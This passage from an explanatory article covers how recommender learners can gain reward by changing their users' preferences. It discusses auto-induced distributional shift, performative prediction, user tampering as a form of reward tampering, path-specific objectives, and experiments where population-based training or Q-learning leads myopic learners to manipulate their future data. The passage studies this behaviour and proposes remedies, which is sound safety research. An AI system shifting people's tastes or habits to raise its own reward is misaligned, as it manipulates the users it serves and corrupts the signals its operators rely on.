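R, the discounted sum of this reward and later ones, replaces the immediate reward r. The ratio π(a | x)/β(a | x) is the *off-policy correction*, where π(a | x) is the probability that the policy in training would show video a, and β(a | x) is the probability under the older policy that produced the log. If the old policy showed the video 2 per cent of the time and the new one would show it 6 per cent of the time, the logged reaction gets a weight of 3. This is the inverse-propensity weighting from the previous section, applied to a learner that changes as it trains.

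The other correction accounts for YouTube showing a page of videos at a time. If the system draws K videos from the policy, a video with probability π appears with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. The gradient of that expression contains the factor K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With K = 10, the factor is about 9.1 for a video with π = 0.01 and about 0.02 for one with π = 0.5. Training therefore strongly raises the probability of good videos that would rarely appear, and nearly stops raising it once a video is almost certain to appear.

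SlateQ, another method from 2019 that YouTube researchers tested, estimates the long-term value of a whole page. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 videos from 1,000, far too many to learn a value for each. SlateQ assumes that the viewer picks at most one video and that everything afterwards depends only on the pick. The value of a page A for a viewer in state s is then

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) · Q(s, i)

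where the sum runs over the videos on the page, P is the chance that the viewer picks video i and Q(s, i) is the expected engagement from then on. If two videos have a 30 and a 20 per cent chance of a click and lead to 20 and 40 more minutes of viewing, the page is worth 6 + 8 = 14 minutes. A myopic ranker would put the first video on top, whereas SlateQ gives more credit to the second.

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that Kuaishou built to bring users back sooner. It is trained to minimise the total time between sessions, added up over many sessions with no fixed end, which is the same as making people open the app more often. If someone opens the app at 8 a.m. and returns at 6 p.m., the ten-hour gap counts against the morning's recommendations, and a policy after which people return in eight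 hours does better.

The signal is harder to learn from than watch time because it arrives hours or days late, a single value covers a whole session of videos, and people return for reasons unrelated to the feed, such as a long bus ride. Cai and colleagues say uncertainty, bias and delay rule out standard algorithms. Kuaishou launched the system fully and reports steady gains in retention and daily active users. It is the clearest case here of a deployed learner whose objective extends beyond a single session, since a change in a user's habits that brings them back sooner directly raises its reward.

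Other operators measure retention but do not train on it. The Kwai and Yandex tests tracked the number of returning or active users, while training rewarded responses to single items. But companies keep the versions that do well in such tests, and this selection can act as a slower form of learning.

### Choosing the reward

| Reward | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | That an item drew attention | Whether it was worth the click |
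| Watch time | How long the viewer stayed | Why they stayed, and whether they regretted it |
| Survey answers | How people rate an experience | People who do not answer, and effects that come later |
| Return visits | That people came back, and how soon | Whether they came from choice or habit |

No signal in the table measures how well the feed serves a person, and optimising for one of them can improve one part of a product while harming another. In a randomised comparison at Pinterest, Hou and colleagues found that fetching shopping items for every request raised saves of shopping posts by about 32 per cent but lowered saves overall by 2.65 per cent. The change would have looked like a success if the recommender's reward had been shopping clicks.

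*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot establish whether users are satisfied, and trains a model on their answers to questions about the video they have just seen. These answers capture immediate experience, unlike questionnaires about long-term interests or values. They are also extremely rare. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) reports that survey answers are orders of magnitude scarcer than engagement data, and proposes using them as a check rather than as training data. If product changes that raise engagement tend to lower reported satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement.

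Platforms have mostly dealt with the shortage of survey answers by predicting the missing ones. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), YouTube trained a model on the answers it receives, uses it to predict how everyone else would have answered, and adds the prediction as one more term in the ranking. Several platforms found that a single model of this type was less accurate for some content or users than for others, for instance on cats compared with politics. A survey reward on a large feed is therefore largely a prediction, made from the same behavioural signals that surveys were meant to correct.

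A small field study suggests how far people's viewing can differ from what they say they want. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks people, as they scroll, what they want more or less of. It then simulates viewing behaviour to steer the feed, and inserts and removes videos. Fifteen people took part for ten days. With the full system, videos people had said they wanted appeared 49 per cent of the time and took up 59 per cent of viewing time, against 20 and 21 per cent for those who had to start the process themselves. With so few people the figures are rough, and the extension's own insertions account for part of the difference. But people here watched more of what they had asked for once the feed offered it, so their earlier watch time reflected what was available as well as their tastes.

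### Feedback loops that operators have seen

Logs from an older policy can mislead a new ranker as well as leave gaps in its training data. Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at Spotify in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*. If the old policy offered instrumental tracks mainly to people who listen all day, a new ranker may learn that instrumental tracks cause long listening, when the listeners were the reason. They trained a ranker with a penalty on information about the listener that leaks into the description of the track. This ranker matched the production model on logged data and did substantially better in a test with millions of users. The improvement did not show up in the logged data because the old policy had produced that data.

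When someone taps on an image on Pinterest, a model decides whether to fetch related shopping items. Hou and colleagues train the model on a small slice of traffic where this decision is random, so the model's past choices do not determine which requests got shopping items. Their preferred version cut fetches by around 40 per cent, and saves on that part of the site rose by 1.10 per cent. In live use, however, the share of requests that triggered a fetch fell slowly from month to month.

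Hou and colleagues suggest how a feedback loop could arise, but leave a full analysis to later work. The model relies partly on a user's recent shopping activity. If it fetches fewer shopping items, the user has fewer chances to shop on the site, so their recent activity looks less like a shopper's and the model fetches fewer still. This loop runs through the model's inputs, so it would operate even if the weights never changed, and the coin flips in the training data would not prevent it. Shopping activity outside Pinterest is also among the model's most important inputs, which should slow the loop.

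This account could explain the drift, but so could a change in season, in who visits, or elsewhere in the system. Models trained eight months apart responded almost identically to the same thresholds, which Hou and colleagues take as a sign that underlying shopping intent changes slowly. They saw no significant shift in engagement and no harm, but those measures could not show whether users had become less interested in shopping or the model had merely stopped prompting them.

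## When does a learner gain by changing its users?

The feedback loop that engineers suspect at Pinterest would shift the model's inputs even if the shift didn't increase the model's reward. Other shifts do increase reward, and whether a particular feed learns to cause them depends on how people respond to what it shows and on what its training rewards.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* (ADS) only for changes that the algorithm itself causes. If engineers train a crash predictor on summer data and then use it on snowy roads, its inputs shift, but this is not ADS because the predictor did not cause the snow.

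ADS can be a covariate shift, in who uses the system, or a concept shift, in what a given user wants. Suppose half of a site's visits come from readers who click on 8 stories in 10 and half from readers who click on 2 in 10, so the overall click rate is 0.5. The rate rises to 0.8 if the second group leaves, but also if they stay and their tastes change to match the first group's. An operator who watches only the click rate cannot tell which happened.

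ADS is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake and the collision doesn't happen, so the system changes its own data and makes its prediction false, as intended. They contrast this with a medical case from earlier work, in which asthma patients with pneumonia had a low recorded risk because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that treated them less aggressively because of their low predicted risk would put them in danger.

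Whether a shift in users is acceptable depends on whether it serves the system's purpose. If a news recommender is meant to predict what its existing readers want, Krueger and colleagues regard raising its accuracy by changing the readers as a form of cheating, because it changes the task instead of solving it. An entertainment feed has a less specific purpose, and someone who discovers chess there may be glad of it.

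### A feed with two topics

Suppose a feed shows one user one item at a time, from topic A or topic B. The probability of a click on A is always 0.5. The probability of a click on B starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.05 each time the feed shows B, up to 0.9.

| Items shown | Expected clicks, only A | Expected clicks, only B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 14.1 |

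A myopic learner shows A because its current click rate is 0.5 and B's is 0.3. Compared with showing only A, showing only B loses an average of half a click over the first four items. B matches A's click rate on the fifth item and makes up the loss by the ninth. Mixing the topics doesn't help, because each showing of A delays the higher click rates on B. The best plan is to show only A when fewer than nine items remain and only B when more than nine remain.

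For a learner with no fixed end and a discount factor γ, B is the better choice when

0.3 + 0.05 (γ + γ² + … + γ¹²) > 0.5

There are twelve terms because it takes twelve showings to raise B from 0.3 to 0.9. The condition holds when γ is above about 0.81. If each showing raised B by only 0.001, the feed would still change the user, but 20 items would be far too few to make up for the early loss.

The 4.1 extra clicks over 20 items come entirely from the change in the user. The click count does not measure whether that change was good for the user, since the arithmetic is the same whether B is chess or gambling.

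### Present, hidden, revealed, pursued

Krueger and colleagues separate several things that the word "incentive" tends to run together.

| The incentive is… | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The behaviour would raise performance | Showing only B earns 4.1 more clicks over 20 items |
| Hidden | The learner behaves as if the incentive were absent | A learner with γ = 0 shows A |
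| Revealed | The learner would acquire the behaviour, more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training | A learner trained on total clicks over 20 items can come to favour B |
| Pursued | The learner actually does it | The feed shows B |

An incentive can exist but be hidden. Krueger and colleagues compare this with supervised learning, where a model would score better by fitting the test set, but researchers hide that incentive by not training on it.

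A learner may also fail to pursue an incentive that its training has revealed. In the example, a learner that tries B in runs of three or four will see only losses and may give up on it. So an operator whose feed behaves well cannot conclude that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore tested learners in environments so simple that a revealed incentive would almost certainly show in behaviour, and found that changing only the training method could reveal one.

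Hiding the incentive does not protect the user either. Suppose the myopic learner explores by picking a topic at random on 10 per cent of visits. It shows B about once in 20 visits, so after roughly 100 visits the user has seen B five times and clicks on it with probability 0.55. If the learner's estimates keep up with this change, B now beats A. The learner switches to B, and the user's probability of clicking on B rises to 0.9, although nothing in the learner's objective rewarded the change. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer a learner with no incentive to change preferences, because people should remain free to change their minds, for instance after hearing a good argument.

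### Stable and optimal models

Statisticians study a closely related problem under another name. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. If a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, the rate itself makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data that it brings about:

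PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the error on one observation Z.

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) restates stability to mean that the model's optimality cannot be refuted using the data it produces.

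Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic fits a feed. Say that a model predicts that fans of a topic will finish a clip with probability 0.5 + θ and other viewers with probability 0.5 − θ. The prediction affects what people do, so the true probabilities are

0.5 + (μ + εθ) for fans and 0.5 − (μ + εθ) for others

Here μ is the difference that would exist without the feedback, and ε is the strength of the feedback. If the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

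With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, a model that ignores feedback predicts that 60 per cent of fans will finish, but once it is in use, 62 per cent do. Retraining raises the prediction to 62 per cent, after which 62.4 per cent finish, and repeated retraining settles at 62.5 per cent. The optimal model predicts 66.7 per cent, although only 63.3 per cent finish. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than that of the model retraining settles on, 0.2333 against 0.2344, because overstating the difference between the groups pushes them further apart, and people with more extreme habits are easier to predict.

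Repeated retraining treats each batch of data as given, so it is not rewarded for changing users. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this hides the incentive to change users, whereas minimising performative risk acts on it. Retraining still moved fans from 60 to 62.5 per cent in the example.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and small changes to the model have small enough effects on people. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Under related conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. Without such conditions, they can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

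The theory fits some effects of feeds better than others, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. The user in the A and B example violates this assumption. When the feed shows only B, the user's click rate is 0.3 on the first item and 0.9 on the thirteenth. The two literatures also have different aims. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the data they induce, while Krueger and colleagues want to stop learners from using such changes to score higher when that would be undesirable.

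### Is changing the user reward tampering?

Researchers disagree about whether a feed that changes its users is tampering with its reward. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, and a feed's users supply its reward. The disagreement affects which remedies for reward tampering also apply to feeds.

Both sides reason with *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs with three kinds of node: the agent's decisions, its rewards, and everything else. An arrow means that one thing can influence another, except that an arrow into a decision marks information available at that moment. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a feed that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The user's original opinions inform a model of the user, and that model informs the choice of posts. From the posts, two routes lead to the reward:

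- posts → clicks
- posts → the user's opinions afterwards → clicks

Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it could do better or worse were its decision's effect on that variable to change while its other effects stayed the same. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. Here the user's later opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions do not, because the choice of posts cannot change them. A path shows only that the incentive is possible. The slow-rising version of topic B has the same diagram as the fast-rising one, but over 20 items the feed gains nothing by showing B.

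Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, extend the diagram over time. Most recommenders that use reinforcement learning summarise a user by recent clicks, which Kasirzadeh and Evans argue is incomplete. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends appeared in the cover photos. The system's records for the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for the user's hidden interests, with arrows from each recommendation to that node and from that node to later clicks.

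They then give two definitions of *user tampering*:

- User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if influencing the user's hidden interests is an instrumental goal, meaning that the recommender can influence them and would earn more reward by doing so.
- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, its learned policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have made had the same training taken place in a world where recommendations did not affect interests.

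In the A and B example, tampering is learnable for a feed that counts clicks over 20 items. If the trained feed shows B, it also exploits tampering, because the same training would have led it to show A if B had stayed at 0.3. Kasirzadeh and Evans apply the definitions to a learner in a simulation of political news.

The second definition is closer than "pursued" to the claim that a learner changes people because it gains by doing so, since it compares two training runs rather than just two behaviours. It is still too broad, because the myopic learner that drifted into showing B through random exploration also meets it if that learner keeps only one running estimate per topic. Such a learner would have stayed with A if tastes had been fixed.

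Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as "transition tampering" rather than reward tampering. A feed's reward function is code that turns clicks or likes into numbers, and changing the user doesn't change that code. The user is part of the environment, and the user's interests help determine what happens next. Several remedies for reward tampering therefore don't apply, because they assume that the hidden quantity the agent might interfere with has no effect on the next state of the world. In a feed, the hidden quantity is what the user likes, and it affects the next state, which is a record of what the user clicked.

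*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* refers to a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence people's emotions to generate more likes. If the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to serve useful content, the paper counts this as a present-day case of an agent tampering with its reward process, which includes the means of collecting information for the reward function as well as the function itself. On this view, likes are a measurement of usefulness, and a feed that puts people in a mood to like anything makes that measurement less reliable.

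If the operator only wants clicks, then clicks from a user who has come to love B are as good as any others, and nothing in the reward process has gone wrong. But if the operator uses clicks as evidence that it is serving the user well, those clicks may be misleading. The paper notes that whether an agent has tampered with its reward function depends on which part of the world one interprets as that function, and on conditions that its designers intended to hold. Kasirzadeh and Evans's reading is more practical for studying feeds, because a researcher can apply it without knowing what the operator intended. The reward-tampering reading better explains why someone might object to the change.

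### Rewarding clicks from the user as they were

Both remedies below remove the path to reward that runs through the user's preferences. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the feed for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for actual clicks. The feed then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it still gains by choosing posts that suit the user's original preferences. In the example, a model fixed at the start predicts 20 × 0.3 = 6 clicks from showing B 20 times and 10 clicks from showing A 20 times, so the feed shows A however far ahead it plans.

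The prediction has to describe the user as they were before the feed influenced them. A model trained on ordinary logs would learn that people click on B more after seeing several B posts in a row, which would restore the incentive to change users. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how many clicks each post would get if offered by itself. Kuaishou's reward, the P-Score, is also a prediction, but it would not meet this requirement because its network is trained on users the feed has already influenced.

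The main drawback of relying on an old model of users' preferences is that people also change for their own reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed. A feed using the old model would keep showing this person little politics, even if they often clicked on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that nobody yet knows how to learn a detailed enough model, or how to update it for natural changes without also including changes the feed caused.

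Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call a user's initial preferences a "very crude" baseline for judging preference shifts. They suggest instead using the preferences the user would develop under a recommender that picks at random, which approximates having no recommender. For each item the user chooses, they take its value under the preferences the user actually developed and subtract its value under the baseline preferences. They add up these differences and flag the policy for investigation if the total is large.

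A random recommender can also change its users, though. In the A and B example, it would show B about half the time, and after 20 items the user's click rate for B would be close to 0.8. Most of the change would then count as natural.

Whether B is better than A depends on whether we use the user's preferences from the start or the end. At the start, the user values 20 showings of B at 6 clicks. At the end, the user clicks on B 90 per cent of the time and values the same 20 showings at 18. The value of A is 10 at both times. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies the general problem with a formal model in which people's reward functions can change and the AI can influence them. It compares eight ways of defining what the AI should optimise, and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

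### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the world into a part that the agent may use to earn reward and a *delicate* part that it should not use this way. A state is delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. Their examples include political beliefs, because ranking one set above another may be unethical, and the market price of an asset, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

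A path-specific objective scores an action only by the effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate state. The designer simulates what would happen after each action but sets the delicate state to a value that does not depend on that action. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to choose the value: simulate how the state would evolve under a policy the designer trusts, assume a rule for how it normally drifts, or keep it fixed. Rewarding clicks from a frozen preference model takes the third approach.

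In the A and B feed, today's item affects later clicks only by changing the user's taste. If the objective excludes that effect, the feed compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows A, as a myopic learner would. A path-specific objective differs from a myopic one when today's item also affects later clicks in other ways. For example, if a satisfying item makes the user more likely to return tomorrow, a path-specific objective can count tomorrow's clicks, which a myopic objective ignores.

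The method also lets the agent respond to changes it did not seek. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent trained on a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as fixed goes the long way. If that agent sometimes acts at random and pushes the person in by chance, it then takes the short way. A feed built like this would adapt to a user who took up topic B on a friend's advice, but it would also adapt to a taste that its own random exploration had created.

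Farquhar and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues. They treated readers' interests as delicate but their loyalty to the site as fair to influence. All three versions slowed the drift in interests but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent extra training time. Simulated readers become keener on whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their interests, and accurate recommendations change them faster by repeating the same topics.

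Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability, though Perdomo and colleagues use the word in a different sense. Something stable in Farquhar's sense can still be manipulated deliberately, but is unlikely to be harmed by accident. Farquhar and colleagues think political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand competing influences. They also say stability could fail, because the content that best fits someone's present views might radicalise them. One example is enough to show that a system is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem.

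The method also requires a correct causal diagram, but real situations don't divide neatly into nodes. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure path-specific effects, so designers must rely on simulation or further assumptions. They must also observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard when it consists of beliefs.

Someone also has to decide which states are delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. They don't class loyalty as delicate because a service may fairly earn it by being good. Under that choice, Kuaishou's retention learner, which earns more reward when people reopen the app sooner, would keep its incentive. If the designers classed the habit of opening the app as delicate, the same method would remove that incentive.

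## How can a learner that looks one step ahead come to favour changing its users?

A path-specific objective requires a causal diagram, a simulation and a decision about what counts as delicate. Setting the discount factor to zero is far simpler and seems to hide the same incentive, because a myopic learner gets no credit for later rewards from changing its users. Krueger and colleagues tested whether myopic learners ignore later benefits, and found that plain ones almost always ignored them. When a second process selected among the learners, however, many gave up immediate reward for later reward, and one kind of learner sometimes did so without any selection.

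The second process is a form of *meta-learning*, the use of machine learning to choose or tune learning algorithms. An *inner loop* trains each learner as usual. An *outer loop* compares the trained learners and chooses which learners or settings to keep. An earlier version of the work, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, warned specifically about combining online training with meta-learning.

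### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of the experiments is population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After every T steps of ordinary training (the *interval*), it does three things:

1. It scores each learner.
2. It overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, including both their weights and their settings, such as the learning rate.
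3. It makes small random changes to the settings, but not to the weights.

Most tuning methods choose only settings, so they can encourage a behaviour only indirectly. Population-based training copies weights, so if one learner develops a high-scoring behaviour by chance, the outer loop can spread it directly, and can do so many times in a single run.

### A prediction that makes the next one easier

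Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests. In each, a learner can do well either in the intended way or by changing its own future data. It fails if it does the latter.

In the supervised test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two random numbers, u and v, at every step. Its loss is its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. The variance of v is always 1. The variance of u is σ² in one hidden state and zero in the other, the easy state, where u is always 0. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for v, the environment moves to the easy state for the next step.

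Predicting just over 0.5 for v adds 0.25 to the expected squared error on v. If σ² = 1, a learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers has a total expected error of 2 per step, while one that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for v has an error of 1.25. But at each step the hidden state is already set, so 0 is the better prediction for v, and ordinary gradient descent pulls the prediction back towards 0.

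### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the reinforcement learning test, the learner chooses at each step to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice, which it cannot see:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating in both rows, so a learner that counts only the present reward should defect. But cooperating adds 1 to the next step's reward, so it gives a higher total discounted reward whenever the discount factor is above 1/2. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 a step, while one that always cooperates earns 0.

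A feed faces a similar choice if showing some item loses it a few clicks today but makes the user more responsive tomorrow. The test is therefore meant to detect cooperation, although the word usually suggests something good.

The policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. The inner loop trains it using REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero. Population-based training tunes the learning rate and scores each learner by its reward on the last step of the interval.

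The learners passed both tests without an outer loop but often failed with population-based training. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner for the outer loop to copy. Failures were also more common with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to act. The rewards and the discount factor were the same throughout, so the outer loop alone accounts for the change.

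### Why selection favours cooperation

An outer loop can reward cooperation just by optimizing reward over more steps than the learners it selects. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE algorithm that adjusts the learners to raise their total reward over the last T steps. Over ten steps, a learner that always defects earns −5 and one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation appeared with this outer loop only when T was greater than 1.

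Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when T was 1, so that each score covered a single step. The explanation is that a learner's current policy is evidence of what it did on the previous step. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p at every step. Its average reward is

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

where the first p is the benefit of having probably cooperated last time. This comes to −0.45 for p = 0.1 and −0.05 for p = 0.9. The outer loop compares learners with different values of p, so on average it favours the ones that cooperate more. The inner loop compares the two actions available to one learner whose previous move is already fixed, so it favours defecting.

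In a population of five learners, all cooperate at first, and after every step the outer loop overwrites the lowest scorer with a copy of the highest scorer. Then learner 1 switches to defecting. Krueger and colleagues give the start of this example, and the later rows follow from the same rules.

| Step | Rewards | What the outer loop does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learner 1 gets 1/2, the rest 0 | Copies learner 1 over learner 2 |
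| 2 | Learner 2 gets 1/2, learner 1 gets −1/2, the rest 0 | Copies learner 2 over learner 1, so both still defect |
| 3 | Learners 1 and 2 get −1/2, the rest 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1 |
| 4 | Learner 1 gets −1, learner 2 gets −1/2, the rest 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1 again |
| 5 | Learner 2 gets −1/2, the rest 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 2 |

A learner that defects scores higher for one step, while it still benefits from its own earlier cooperation. After that, defectors score lower than the other learners, and the outer loop removes them.

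### Q-learning without an outer loop

The correlation between past and present choices can mislead a single learner too. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With a discount factor of zero, each estimate in this experiment is the average reward the action has earned so far.

If the previous move were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would correctly defect. But the learner explores on only 10 per cent of steps, so it mostly repeats itself. If each action follows the same action with probability q, then

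average for cooperating = q − 1
average for defecting = 1/2 − q

so cooperating looks better whenever q is above 3/4.

But the learner can't settle on cooperation. While it cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 1/2 each, which raises its estimate for defecting above its estimate for cooperating. It then defects several times in a row, earns −1/2 for each defection after the first, and goes back to cooperating. In 3 of the 5 runs that Krueger and colleagues show first, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and the two estimates stayed close together. In the full set, 10 of 30 runs failed like this, and the failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

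These failures occurred in runs where Krueger and colleagues set the initial state to "cooperated" and gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting after defecting, with its reward of −1/2. Without such a start, the learner always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but the failure rate of one in three is weak evidence about other settings.

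Theoretical work on similar learners fits this result. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study settings where the outcome depends on both the learner's policy and the action it takes. They prove that a learner which chooses by estimated values can converge only to a policy whose actions are all optimal given that policy. Constant cooperation fails this condition, since defecting once against a cooperative past earns 1/2 instead of 0. A learner may still cooperate most of the time without converging, as the Q-learners did.

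Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, find a related pattern with two Q-learners playing against each other. Each player has two dollars and can keep them or invest them in a pool that grows by a factor g and is then split equally. With g = 1.8, each player gets $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does, but each earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does. In simulations with 10 per cent exploration, the learners mostly invested when g was large, even though they had no memory of past play and so could not punish each other.

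Each learner rarely tries the action it currently rates lower, so its estimate for that action goes out of date. Both learners then tend to switch at about the same time, and each estimates the value of investing from rounds in which the other also invested. Banchio and Mantegazza show the effect disappears if the algorithm updates the estimates for all actions at the same speed. Their simulations used two players and a discount factor of 0.9, so the parallel with a myopic learner facing its own past is an inference.

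This route to cooperation should be weaker in a feed whose model has access to what the user was recently shown. If the learner in the test had access to its previous move, it would keep a separate average for each row of the table, and defecting would score 1/2 higher in both rows. Many deployed rankers take recent history as input, so they have part of this information. An outer loop that adds up reward over many steps would favour cooperation even if the learner had access to its previous move.

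The unit tests assess training methods and are harder to apply to a finished model. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a post by one of the paper's authors, proposes giving language models the same dilemma. It notes that the tester would have to find a way to tell the model its goal. A model might also cooperate only because it imitates goal-directed people in its training text.

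### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then tested whether an outer loop has the same effect in a crude model of a news recommender. The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step:

1. The simulation draws a user, with loyal types more likely to appear.
2. The recommender, a small neural network that learns to predict clicks, puts one type of article at the top.
3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests.
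4. The user type becomes more or less loyal, depending on its interest in the top article, and its interest in that type of article always rises.

Krueger and colleagues designed their simulation so that users change no matter which recommender runs the site. The experiment tests whether an outer loop makes them change more. In each of 20 trials, the researchers trained 20 recommenders, each on its own copy of the site. The outer loop was population-based training, which replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps. The comparison runs used the same random seeds but no outer loop.

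With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. The results held in other simulation settings as long as the site started with a roughly even mix of users and the mix could change faster than interests did.

Accurate recommendations by themselves speed up the change in users' interests, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Below about 60 per cent accuracy, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did, and above that it changed them more. They conclude that only relatively strong recommenders can act on the incentive. The comparison does not fully separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of accuracy, because accuracy is partly a result of the change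 in users, who are easier to predict when only one type is left on the site.

Farquhar and colleagues reran this simulation with 100 random seeds to test path-specific objectives, changing only how the outer loop chose which recommenders to copy. Interests drifted more slowly as a result, which is more direct evidence that ordinary selection had been favouring recommenders because they changed users.

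### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each step. If N is larger than the outer loop's interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection.

Suppose ten learners play the prisoner's dilemma, and nine always defect while one always cooperates. If each learner stays in its own copy of the environment, the cooperator earns 0 and the others earn −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. If the learners rotate, the cooperator always arrives in a copy that a defector has just left and earns −1. The defector that takes the cooperator's previous place earns 1/2, and the other eight earn −1/2. The cooperator has the lowest score, so the outer loop removes it.

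In both unit tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop, and it prevented every Q-learning failure. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

Swapping learners between copies of the site didn't work in the news simulation. The copies began with the same users but drifted apart, so a recommendation that suited one copy could be wrong for the next. Krueger and colleagues found that swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and made no significant difference to the change in users when there was one. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment, swapping reduced the drift in interests early on because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later it made them more accurate, and interests drifted further than without swapping.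 Farquhar and colleagues add that swapping weakens the incentive to change users over many steps but doesn't remove it, because each learner eventually returns to every copy and can benefit from changes it made there.

### A/B tests as an outer loop

A company that A/B tests versions of its recommender and keeps the winner is also running an outer loop. This comparison is an inference from the results of Krueger and colleagues, who did not study A/B tests. If the same people stay in the same group throughout the test, a version that makes its users easier to please scores higher as a result, even if every model tested looks only one step ahead.

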